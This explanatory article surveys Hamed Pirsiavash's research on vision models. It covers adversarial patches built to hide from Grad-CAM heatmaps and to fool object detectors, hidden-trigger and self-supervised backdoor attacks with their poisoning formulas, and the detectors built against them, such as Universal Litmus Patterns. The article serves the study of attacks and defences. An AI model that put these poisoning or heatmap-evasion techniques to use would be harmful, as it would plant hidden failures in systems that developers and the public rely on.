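# Hamed Pirsiavash on backdoor attacks against self-supervised and vision models

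## Background, and the first work on adversarial patches (2018 to 2020)

Hamed Pirsiavash is an associate professor of computer science at UC Davis, where he works on computer vision and machine learning. He received his doctorate from UC Irvine in 2012 under Deva Ramanan, did postdoctoral research with Antonio Torralba at MIT, and joined the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) in autumn 2015. The UC Davis College of Engineering's *Meet Our New Faculty* lists him among its new faculty for the 2021–22 academic year.

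Since 2018, Pirsiavash and his students have studied how an attacker can make an image model fail. They began with printed-looking patches that fool a trained model, then moved on to backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data.

### Stickers, features and backdoors

A car with a camera can recognise stop signs using a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The network turns each photograph into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and its final stage uses them to assign the photograph a category. A well-trained network gives two photographs of stop signs similar features even if the light and angle differ.

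Few developers train such a network from scratch. They usually download one that somebody else trained on a large, general collection of images (pre-training) and train it further on a smaller set of their own, here road signs (fine-tuning). Pre-training long depended on labels written by people, but self-supervised learning doesn't need them. One method, for example, is to train the network to produce similar features for two crops of the same photograph.

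An attacker who wants the car to miss the stop sign can wait until training is over and design an adversarial patch, a sticker with a visible pattern optimised to fool the network. This requires no tampering with the training data. The attacker can instead tamper with some of the training images, which is called data poisoning. Each tampered image is a poison, and the poison rate is the share of the training set made up of poisons. Poisoning makes a backdoor attack possible, in which the network behaves normally except when an image contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. The trigger can be as plain as a yellow square because the network has learned to react to it.

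Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out this attack on stop signs in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, added copies of the stop signs with a trigger the size of a Post-it note pasted on, and changed the labels of those copies from "stop" (the source category) to "speed limit" (the target category). They trained three networks, each with a different trigger, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The networks classified 90% to 94% of patched images (test images with the trigger) as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a customer who tested with clean images would have noticed little. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit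 sign with 95% confidence. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel, and a poison rate of 10% was enough for the attack to work.

The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored network and retrained the last ones on clean photographs of Swedish traffic signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a comparison network built from one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor persisted because three groups of neurons in the layers that weren't retrained responded only to the trigger. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and to 68.3% on clean signs.

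BadNets assumes a powerful attacker who runs the training and hands over the trained model. The attack also leaves evidence in the training data, because anyone who looked through the images would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Pirsiavash's group later removed this evidence by hiding triggers in correctly labelled images.

### How Grad-CAM works

One way to detect a sticker or a trigger is to find which part of the image drove the prediction. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method for this that takes little compute, and several later backdoor defences depend on it.

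The method applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of numbers that records how strongly it responded at each place in the image. Write $R_k(i,j)$ for the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in the last such layer, and $s_c$ for the network's score for category $c$, say "stop sign". Grad-CAM first computes how much the score would change if each response changed a little, then averages those gradients over the grid to get one weight per filter:

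$$w_{k,c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial R_k(i,j)}$$

where $N$ is the number of positions. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, and keeps only the positive values:

$$G^c(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_{k,c}\, R_k(i,j)\Big)$$

Positive values mark places that raise the score for the category, while negative values probably belong to other objects. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces a heatmap, which is coarse because the grid has only 14 by 14 cells in the older networks AlexNet and VGG. Another method slides a small box over the image and records how far the score drops at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods give similar maps. The sliding box requires running the network once for every position, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward run and part of a backward run.

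The weights $w_{k,c}$ linearly approximate everything the network does after the chosen layer. A heatmap is therefore an estimate of which parts of the image mattered to the prediction, and an attacker can try to make that estimate wrong.

### A patch that the heatmap misses

Ordinary adversarial patches show up clearly under Grad-CAM. The attacker fixes a small region of the image with a mask $m$, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and fills it with a pattern $z$. The altered image is

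$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker then adjusts $z$ step by step until the network predicts a chosen category $t$. Earlier attacks had changed every pixel by an invisible amount. A patch changes few pixels, but by as much as the attacker likes, which makes it possible to print one and hold it up to a camera. If a patch in the corner makes a network see a soccer ball in a photograph of a French bulldog, and somebody asks Grad-CAM for the evidence of a soccer ball, the heatmap lights up on the patch.

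Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, a paper they presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2019, designed a patch that avoids this. They minimised a loss with two parts:

$$\ell_{ce}(\tilde{x};t) + \lambda \sum_{ij}\big(\hat{G}^t(\tilde{x}) \odot m\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network assigns high probability to the target category. The second term sums the values inside the patch of $\hat{G}^t$, the Grad-CAM heatmap for the target category, scaled so that all its values sum to one. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding the patch from the heatmap.

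Most of the tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a target chosen at random for each image. The patch covered about 8.2% of the image, so an evenly spread heatmap would put about 8.2% of its heat there. GAIN, the last network in the table, was a harder case because its developers had trained it to produce more accurate heatmaps. They used PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of everyday scenes, with outlines of the objects as a guide.

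| Network | Ordinary patch: target reached | Ordinary patch: heat on patch | Hidden patch: target reached | Hidden patch: heat on patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.26% | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.34% | 37.90% | 94.70% | 3.2% |

Hiding the patch from the heatmap made targeted attacks less successful on the three ImageNet networks. On VGG19, the hidden patch missed its target category about 22% of the time, though only 3% of images kept their original prediction and the remaining misses ended up in some third category. Hiding the patch did not reduce success when the attacker would accept any wrong category. On VGG19, such a patch changed practically every prediction with 2.6% of the heatmap's heat on it.

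A patch that suppresses heat can leave a suspiciously cold spot, which an inspector could learn to look for. Subramanya and colleagues therefore optimised another version to make the map more even by encouraging heat in the opposite top corner. The model predicted the target class on 83.5% of images, and 15% of the heat fell on the patch, compared with 77% for an ordinary patch.

They also trained patches that work on images the attacker has never seen, one for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC categories. Nineteen of the 20 reached their target on at least 84% of test images (the "cow" patch did so on 34%), and none drew more than 3.7% of the heat in Grad-CAM's heatmaps. In the same experiment, the ordinary "bus" patch drew 0.0% of the heat without being optimised to hide, which counts against Grad-CAM even more.

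The paper's argument depends on the patch being small and confined. Other researchers had already changed heatmaps by altering whole images, but this may also change what the network relies on, so the new heatmap could be correct. Here the attacker controls only the pixels inside the patch, so the cause of the wrong prediction must be there, and a heatmap that highlights another area is wrong.

It is less clear how far the effect carries over to other explanation methods. Subramanya and colleagues tested one, the sliding-box method, on GAIN, and the share of heat on the patch dropped from 80.4% to 31.6%. They call this a transfer, and the drop is large, but 31.6% is still nearly four times the patch's share of the image area, and an inspector might well notice it. The attacker also needs full access to the network and must optimise the patch against the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues had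 reported that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial images. The two findings are compatible because the images Selvaraju and colleagues used were made to change only the prediction. Grad-CAM can still help a defender find triggers when the attacker has not prepared for it.

### A patch that never touches the object

A classifier assigns one category to an image, while a detector has to find every object, draw a box around it and name it. Fast detectors such as YOLO (short for "you only look once") process the whole image in a single pass, so the score for a box in the middle can depend on pixels in a corner. This usually helps, because an object's surroundings are a clue to what it is. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, by Saha, Subramanya, Koninika Patil and Pirsiavash (2019), exploits this dependence to attack detectors. The paper was first posted as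 *Adversarial Patches Exploiting Contextual Reasoning in Object Detection* and was presented at a CVPR workshop in 2020. In the stop sign example, their sticker would go on a nearby wall instead of on the sign.

For every possible box, YOLOv2 outputs the probability that the box contains an object and the probability of each category given that it does, then multiplies the two. The attack lowers only the category probability, and only where objects of the chosen category are actually present. Saha and colleagues restricted the attack this way because making a detector report dozens of nonexistent objects would also ruin its score but would not test the role of context. For the same reason, they ignored false detections on the patch itself when they scored the results.

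The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in the top-left corner of a 416-by-416 image, less than 6% of the area, and the test used only photographs in which no object of the chosen category overlapped it. Average precision combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, and mAP is the mean over categories. Optimising a separate patch for each PASCAL VOC photograph lowered mAP from 76.0 to 55.4. A white square or random noise in the same place had no effect, so the drop came from the patch's pattern rather than from covering the corner.

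A single patch per category, learned on half of the photographs and tested on the other half, did as much damage, reducing mAP from 76.9 to 56.2. The effect varied widely by category. Precision fell from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes and from 75.4 to 65.2 for people, but hardly changed for dining tables. On KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a moving car, such patches reduced precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. Saha and colleagues describe the attack as practical, and suggest that someone could paste a patch on a wall or show it on a hacked billboard. However, their experiments were all digital, with the patch at one fixed place in the image file.

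As a remedy they proposed Grad-Defense, which uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM but during training. For each detected box, it measures how strongly the responses at each position of a middle layer influence the box's score, scales those influences to sum to one, and penalises the share that lies outside the box. The detector thus learns to judge an object mainly by the object. They compared this with several other ways of training, and optimised new patches against each resulting model:

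| Training | mAP, clean images | mAP, with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| Objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| Later filters shrunk to a single cell | 59.55 | 59.57 |
| Penalty on gradients at the pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.47 | 50.47 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.01 | 41.55 |

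Grad-Defense lowers the score on clean images by less than one point and recovers about 8.6 of the 20.6 points lost to the patch. That is the best result in the table under attack, but the patch still lowers the defended detector's score by 11 points. The patch has no effect on the detector with shrunken filters, whose later layers can no longer gather information from far away. This is good evidence that the attack works through context. That detector also scores 17 points lower on clean images, which shows how much context helps detection. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images, did worse than no defence, and the longer version took almost six days.

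Two simpler defences helped only when the attacker didn't account for them. A separate network trained to spot patches was right 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 5.5% when Saha and colleagues also optimised the patch to fool it. The new patch did nearly as much damage as the original. Blurring the image raised mAP under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but a patch optimised to account for the blur lowered it to 53.3.

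The paper also modifies Grad-CAM to work with object detectors. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, which discards their locations. In a photograph of three boats, it highlighted all three as the evidence for one. The modified version, DetGrad-CAM, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position before summing, which keeps the explanation close to the bounding box being explained.

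### Whether patches still fool detectors

Patches placed on an object still work against much newer detectors. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) put patches on people and attacked YOLOv10. They then retrained the detector on those patches, optimised new patches against it, and repeated the cycle up to five times. Retraining helped against the patches it had used, but later patches were on average stronger, and the researchers concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's output scores, not its weights. It strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, both convolutional, and had a smaller but substantial effect on YOLOS, which uses the newer transformer design. Patches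 made for image classifiers do less harm to detectors by themselves. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), they lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 36.9 to 33.6, and adding image noise lowered it further to 20.9. Patches and noise together lowered the mAP of YOLO-v11 from 45.7 to 25.5.

The evidence that patches beside an object, the kind Saha and colleagues studied, work in the physical world is weaker. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared patches on car roofs with strips laid around the cars, using YOLOv3, a close successor of the detector that Saha and colleagues attacked. In simulation, the strips worked best and cut the detector's objectness scores by 86% on average. In photographs of real cars with printed patches, the roof patch worked best, which Woo and Lee attribute to it being consistently visible. The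 distance between the patch and the object also matters. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), an attack on YOLOv5 used a pattern beside a stop sign, and its success rate dropped from 95.5% to 51.5% as the pattern moved away from the sign. Beyond 30 centimetres, the pattern had a negligible effect.

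## Triggers hidden in correctly labelled images, and a test for backdoored models (2019 to 2020)

The poisoned training images in BadNets had a visible trigger and a wrong label, either of which could give the attack away. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash removed both in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (AAAI 2020). Their poisoned images look like ordinary photographs of the target category and have that category's label, which makes this a clean-label attack. The trigger does not appear in any of them, and the attacker reveals it only once the model is in use.

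The victim in this scenario fine-tunes a downloaded network on photographs from the web. The attacker only has to post poisoned images online where the victim will collect them, and doesn't touch the network or the training process.

### How the hidden-trigger attack works

In one of the tests, the source category was coffeepots and the target category was Scottish deerhounds. The attacker wanted a network that recognises both correctly but mistakes a coffeepot with the trigger on it for a deerhound. The attack starts from a photograph of a deerhound, $t$, and a photograph of a coffeepot with the trigger pasted on, $\tilde{s}$. It then searches for a third image $z$, the poison, that looks like the deerhound but has the features of the patched coffeepot:

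$$\min_z\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-t\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the network's list of features for an image, usually from the layer just before the last one. The constraint keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original photograph. In most experiments $\epsilon$ was 16, on a scale from 0 to 255. The search repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly to bring the features closer together, then pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit.

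If the victim fine-tunes only the last layer, the features stay fixed and training fits a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary between the two categories in feature space. Patched coffeepots normally fall on the coffeepot side. The poisons lie close to them but carry the label "deerhound", so training shifts the boundary to put the poisons on the deerhound side. Many patched coffeepots end up on that side too. Clean coffeepots lie further from the poisons, and most remain on the coffeepot side.

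A single poison made this way might work only for one coffeepot photograph, with the trigger in one position. To make the attack general, Saha and colleagues optimised a batch of poisons together. At every step they drew a new random set of source photographs and pasted the trigger on each at a random position. They paired each poison with a patched photograph close to it in feature space and moved the poison slightly closer to that photograph. Over thousands of steps the poisons spread to cover the whole cluster of patched source images. Making 100 poisons took about five minutes on one graphics card.

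### What the experiments found

The main experiment used AlexNet on ten random pairs of ImageNet categories. The triggers were random 4-by-4 grids of colour, enlarged to 30 by 30 pixels and smoothed. Each covered 1.8% of a 224-by-224 image. The victim's training set had 800 clean images of each category plus 100 poisoned images, a poison rate of 5.9%. The victim retrained only the last layer.

The poisoned classifier was right on 98.2% of clean test images but only 43.7% of patched source images. A classifier trained without poisons scored 98.7% on the same patched images, so the errors weren't caused by the trigger covering up the object. Results varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Pairs of dog breeds were about as vulnerable as random pairs, with 41.9% accuracy on patched images.

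Trigger size affected accuracy on patched images much more than $\epsilon$, the limit on pixel changes. Accuracy was 63.0% with a 15-by-15 trigger and 11.8% with a 60-by-60 one, though a trigger that large may hide part of the object. Halving $\epsilon$ to 8 raised accuracy only from 43.7% to 46.0%.

Hiding the trigger cost the attacker little. Saha and colleagues compared their poisons with BadNets poisons:

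| Number of poisons | Accuracy on patched images, BadNets | Accuracy on patched images, hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% |

The attack is harder when the classifier has more than two categories, because a misread source image can then end up in a category other than the target. In a 20-category classifier, 400 poisoned images sent 69.3% of patched source images to the target. In a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the rate was 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63% with 1,000.

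In the 20-category test, each category had about 1,100 clean training images. If the 1,000-category test had a similar number per category, 400 poisons would be less than 0.04% of its training set but over a quarter of the images labelled as the target category, and 1,000 poisons would be nearly half of those images.

The attack was weakest when the trigger had to work on images from any category. In the 20-category classifier, it then succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Saha and colleagues suggest that a small set of poisoned images cannot represent such varied source images.

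They also tested whether a defender could find the poisons with spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018. The method relies on the poisons in a category forming a separate cluster in feature space. It finds the directions in which the features vary most, scores each image by how far it lies along them, and removes the highest scorers. The researchers specified which category contained the poisons and set the defence to remove 135 of the 900 images. It removed no poisons in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two.

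A random choice of 135 images would have included about 15 poisons, so in those eight pairs the score ranked the poisons as more typical of the category than many clean photographs. This is strong evidence against that particular test, which its inventors had designed for mislabelled images with visible triggers.

### Whether the attack is practical

Saha and colleagues call their attack more practical than earlier backdoors because a victim who looks through the data will find nothing wrong. But the attacker has to compute the poisons using the features of the same pre-trained network that the victim will fine-tune. The attack also depends on those features changing little during fine-tuning, and in most of the tests they were frozen.

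One experiment relaxed this condition. The researchers made poisons using features from an earlier layer and compared two victims. Accuracy on patched images was 50.4% for the victim who retrained only the last layer and 64.6% for the one who retrained the last three, while both scored about 98% on clean images. Retraining more layers weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The researchers did not test retraining the whole network.

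Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how much this and several other attacks depend on the conditions of the original experiments. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, and began close to the original set-up, with 800 poisons, an AlexNet variant and an 8-by-8 trigger. They then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials of each version:

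| Condition | Success rate of the hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 69% |
| Trigger of 3 by 3 pixels | 20% |
| Pre-training with random crops and flips | 11% |
| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet | 18% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained on a different dataset | 25% |
| Poisons made on AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2% |

The test in the "different dataset" row changed both the data and the network. It used ResNet-18, which had already reduced success to 18%, so the change of network could account for the whole drop. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that transfer to new data may be less vulnerable than the original CIFAR-10 set-up, in which the victim fine-tuned on images from the same collection used for pre-training. The evidence that the attacker needs to know the victim's network is clearer.

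They also set up a standard benchmark with a 5-by-5 trigger, a pixel limit of 8 and a poison rate of 1%. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 10.0% of the time when the victim fine-tuned the network the attacker had used, and 2.67% of the time when the victim trained from scratch.

To estimate how many poisons an attacker could realistically plant, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 category and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. In the main ImageNet experiment, poisons made up 11% of the target category, which is within that range. The 1,000-category results would probably require an attacker to post images on many sites.

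Training from scratch defeats the attack for a simple reason: the features that the attacker matched do not exist in the victim's network. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, kept the correct labels and the hidden trigger but replaced the matching of features with the matching of gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training step pushes the network's weights. Let $g_{train}$ be the gradient from training on the poisons with their correct labels, and $g_{adv}$ the gradient that would teach the network to assign patched source images to the target category. The attacker adjusts the poisons to minimise

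$$1-\frac{g_{train}\cdot g_{adv}}{\|g_{train}\|\,\|g_{adv}\|}$$

which is zero when the two point the same way. Ordinary training on the poisons then moves the weights as though the victim were training on mislabelled images with the trigger. Two additions made the attack much stronger. The attacker poisons the images that produce the largest gradients, and periodically retrains a stand-in network on the unfinished poisons to keep up with how a victim's network would respond.

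When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and the victim trained from scratch, the hidden-trigger attack averaged 4.09% success across three types of network, compared with 80.47% for Sleeper Agent. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent reached 44% with 0.05% of the images poisoned. When the attacker made the poisons on a ResNet-18 and the victim used another type of network, Sleeper Agent's success on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30%. Using several types of network to make the poisons raised it above 50%. The spectral signatures defence worked better against Sleeper Agent than against the hidden-trigger attack, cutting success from 85% to 37% on ResNet-18.

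Souri and colleagues also describe the older attack as effective only on hand-selected pairs of categories. The original experiments don't support this, since accuracy on patched images was similar for random pairs (43.7%) and hand-picked ones (42.8%). Their stronger criticism cites research in which people detected poisons by inspection, which casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 16 brightness levels is invisible. Sleeper Agent's own success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 85% to 37% when the limit was lowered from 16 levels to 8.

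*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) studies another kind of attack and supports the idea that a backdoor weakens when features move. The attacker tampers with the pre-trained network itself, aiming for a backdoor that works after the victim fine-tunes the network. CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned images, was harder to backdoor than ResNet-50, probably because its features shift more during clean fine-tuning. One earlier attack's success rate fell by 97.9 percentage points when the victim fine-tuned CLIP on remote-sensing images. The new attack uses fine-tuning to activate the backdoor, and its success rate rose by 57 points on average, so fine-tuning does not reliably protect against an attacker who has planned for it.

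### Universal Litmus Patterns

A company that downloads a trained model usually can't search the training data for poisons, because it doesn't have the data. In *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019, published at CVPR 2020), Kolouri, Saha, Pirsiavash and Heiko Hoffmann proposed a test that needs only the model. The test feeds a few specially designed images to the suspect network and uses its outputs to predict whether it has a backdoor.

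The designers learn these images, the litmus patterns, from a large collection of networks that they have trained themselves, half of them clean and half backdoored. Write $f_n$ for network $n$, $c_n$ for its true status (clean or backdoored), and $z_1,\dots,z_M$ for the patterns. Each network processes all $M$ patterns and produces one score per category for each. A small classifier $h$ takes the combined list of scores and estimates the probability of a backdoor. Training minimises

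$$\sum_{n}\mathcal{L}\big(h(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)),\,c_n\big)+\lambda\sum_{m}R(z_m)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ penalises wrong verdicts and $R$ keeps the patterns smooth. The networks $f_n$ stay fixed while training adjusts both the classifier and the pixels of the patterns. The patterns start out as noise and gradually become images to which clean and backdoored networks respond differently. Kolouri and colleagues think each pattern turns into a collage of many possible triggers, so a network that has learned any similar trigger will react to it.

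They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and type of network. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Tiny-ImageNet. The backdoors were BadNets-style. Of the 20 triggers, ten appeared only in the networks used for learning the patterns and the other ten only in the test networks.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the test gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

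| Dataset and type of network | 10 noise images | Trigger search | 1 pattern | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 0.58 | not tested | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.54 | not tested | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

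The noise images went through the same kind of classifier but were not optimised, so the difference in results comes from learning the pixels. The trigger search is a simplified version of Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that tries to reconstruct a trigger. For every pair of categories, it looks for a small patch that turns images of one into the other, and a patch that works too easily suggests a backdoor. The search took about 30 minutes per traffic-sign network, compared with 20 milliseconds for the litmus patterns. The 20 milliseconds don't include the time needed to train the thousand or more networks from which the patterns are learned.

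Patterns learned on one fixed VGG or ResNet design also worked on networks with random depths and widths and, less well, on networks from the other family. Changing the trigger size affected detection more. Patterns learned from 7-by-7 triggers detected networks backdoored with 5-by-5 triggers with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80. An attacker with full access to the patterns and the classifier could train a backdoored network that passed the test. The outputs of such networks still differed from those of clean ones, so a defender could perhaps retrain the classifier to catch them, but Kolouri and colleagues left that for future work.

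### How later detectors compare

The litmus patterns scored much lower in independent tests. Several of these tests used TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, challenged researchers to pick out backdoored models from large mixed collections. The models in the first round classified artificial traffic signs, and the triggers were randomly shaped polygons.

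*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.59 for litmus patterns on that round, against 0.91 for its own method, K-Arm. K-Arm reconstructs triggers as Neural Cleanse does, but spends most of its time on the categories where the search is going well. It took 290 seconds per model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the litmus patterns. The paper suggests two reasons for the litmus patterns' low score: the categories differed from one TrojAI model to the next, whereas Kolouri and colleagues had kept them fixed, and the triggers had few features in common, so the classifier fitted the training models too closely. The litmus patterns could not be used in later rounds because the models varied too much in structure.

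A second evaluation, in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021), gave litmus patterns a similar score but ranked the older methods differently. On two types of first-round network, litmus patterns had AUCs of 0.62 and 0.63, while Neural Cleanse had 0.56 and 0.42. In the K-Arm experiments, Neural Cleanse scored 0.73 on the round's training models. The 2021 paper's own detector, which looks for unusual correlations between early and late layers, scored 0.87 and 0.69 on the two network types.

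The method also has difficulty with weaker backdoors. In *HaS-Nets* (2020), ten litmus patterns detected both conventional backdoors but only one of eight weakened ones. *HaS-Nets* also objects that the method assumes the size of the trigger, which fits the drop Kolouri and colleagues saw when the size changed.

Trigger reconstruction has also worked on the hidden-trigger attack. The best version of K-Arm correctly distinguished six ImageNet models with hidden-trigger backdoors from seven clean ones, taking a little over an hour per model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a backdoor can be detected in the trained model even when the poisoned images are hard to find in the training data.

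The idea of testing a model without any data has lasted better than the litmus patterns themselves. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, list litmus patterns among the early methods of this kind. Their own detector examines the weights of the last layer, where a backdoor tends to leave unusual values for the target category, without running the network. On a benchmark with over 5,000 backdoored models, it caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model.

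Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the defender has a reference set of other models, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. They judge trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, although it takes a lot of computation. Removing a detected backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem.

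## Backdoors in models that learn from unlabelled images (2021 to 2022)

The hidden-trigger attack relied on labels: each poison had the features of a patched coffeepot but the label "deerhound". Self-supervised training uses no labels, but *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021; published at CVPR 2022), by Saha, Tejankar, Soroush Abbasi Koohpayegani and Pirsiavash, showed that an attacker can still plant a backdoor, and with a simpler method.

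### Learning from two views of one image

The attack works best on methods such as MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, which train a network to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar features. The copies, called views, come from random cropping, flipping, blurring and colour changes. The crops may show different parts of the photograph, so the network has to represent something they share, which is often the object.

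A network could satisfy this goal by giving every image the same features. Contrastive methods prevent this by also pushing the features of different photographs apart. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, minimises the following loss for two views $i$ and $j$ of one photograph, with features $z_i$ and $z_j$:

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

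Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and $k$ runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss is small when $z_i$ is much closer to $z_j$ than to the views of other photographs.

MoCo v2 uses a similar loss, with a stored queue of 65,536 features from other images. BYOL trains one network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, without comparing different images. MSF, which Pirsiavash's group developed, extends BYOL by also pulling each view towards its nearest neighbours among other images.

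Labels come in only after this pre-training, when a developer fits a linear classifier to the features using a small labelled set.

### The attack and its results

The attacker pastes a trigger at random positions on photographs of one category, such as Rottweilers, posts them online and waits for a scraper to collect them. The attacker needs no labels, no control over training and no knowledge of the victim's network or training method. If the attack works, the victim's classifier labels images that contain the trigger as Rottweilers.

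The trigger is visible in the poisoned images, unlike in the hidden-trigger attack. Saha and colleagues argue that nobody will look at the images, because inspecting a large dataset takes about as much effort as labelling it. They give the example of SEER, a model trained on a billion Instagram images.

They tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories with about 1,300 training images each. For each of ten target categories, they took a different trigger from the hidden-trigger paper, enlarged it to 50 by 50 pixels and pasted it on half of the category's images. This made about 650 poisoned images per category, or 0.5% of the training set. After pre-training, they trained a linear classifier on 1% of the labels and tested it on 5,000 new images with the trigger pasted on. Of these, 4,950 came from other categories, so at most 4,950 could be false positives,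 meaning images wrongly assigned to the target category.

For comparison, they attacked three methods that do not match views. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the order of shuffled image pieces, RotNet trains one to tell how far an image has been rotated, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The table shows averages over the ten targets.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images, backdoored model | False positives on patched images, clean model | False positives on patched images, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
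|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 60.1% | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 47 | 58 | 1% |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| MAE | 64.6% | 13 | 82 | 2% |

The backdoored models were as accurate on clean images as models trained without poisoned images. Using more clean labels did not protect the victim. When the researchers fitted the classifier on 10% of the labels, false positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF.

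Results varied widely between targets. With BYOL, the trigger produced 3,682 false positives for "gas mask", a success rate of 74%, but only 289 for "vacuum cleaner". With MSF, false positives ranged from 14 for "Rottweiler" to 2,520 for "ambulance". The same target could be easy to attack under one method and hard under another. "Tabby cat", for example, had 1,480 false positives with MoCo v2 and 35 with MSF. Each category had its own trigger, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the category from that of the trigger.

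The attack's success also depended heavily on the poison rate. With MoCo v2, poisoning every image in the target category (a rate of 1%) raised the average number of false positives from 461 to 1,683. At a rate of 0.05%, or about 65 poisoned images, the backdoored model produced hardly more false positives than a clean one.

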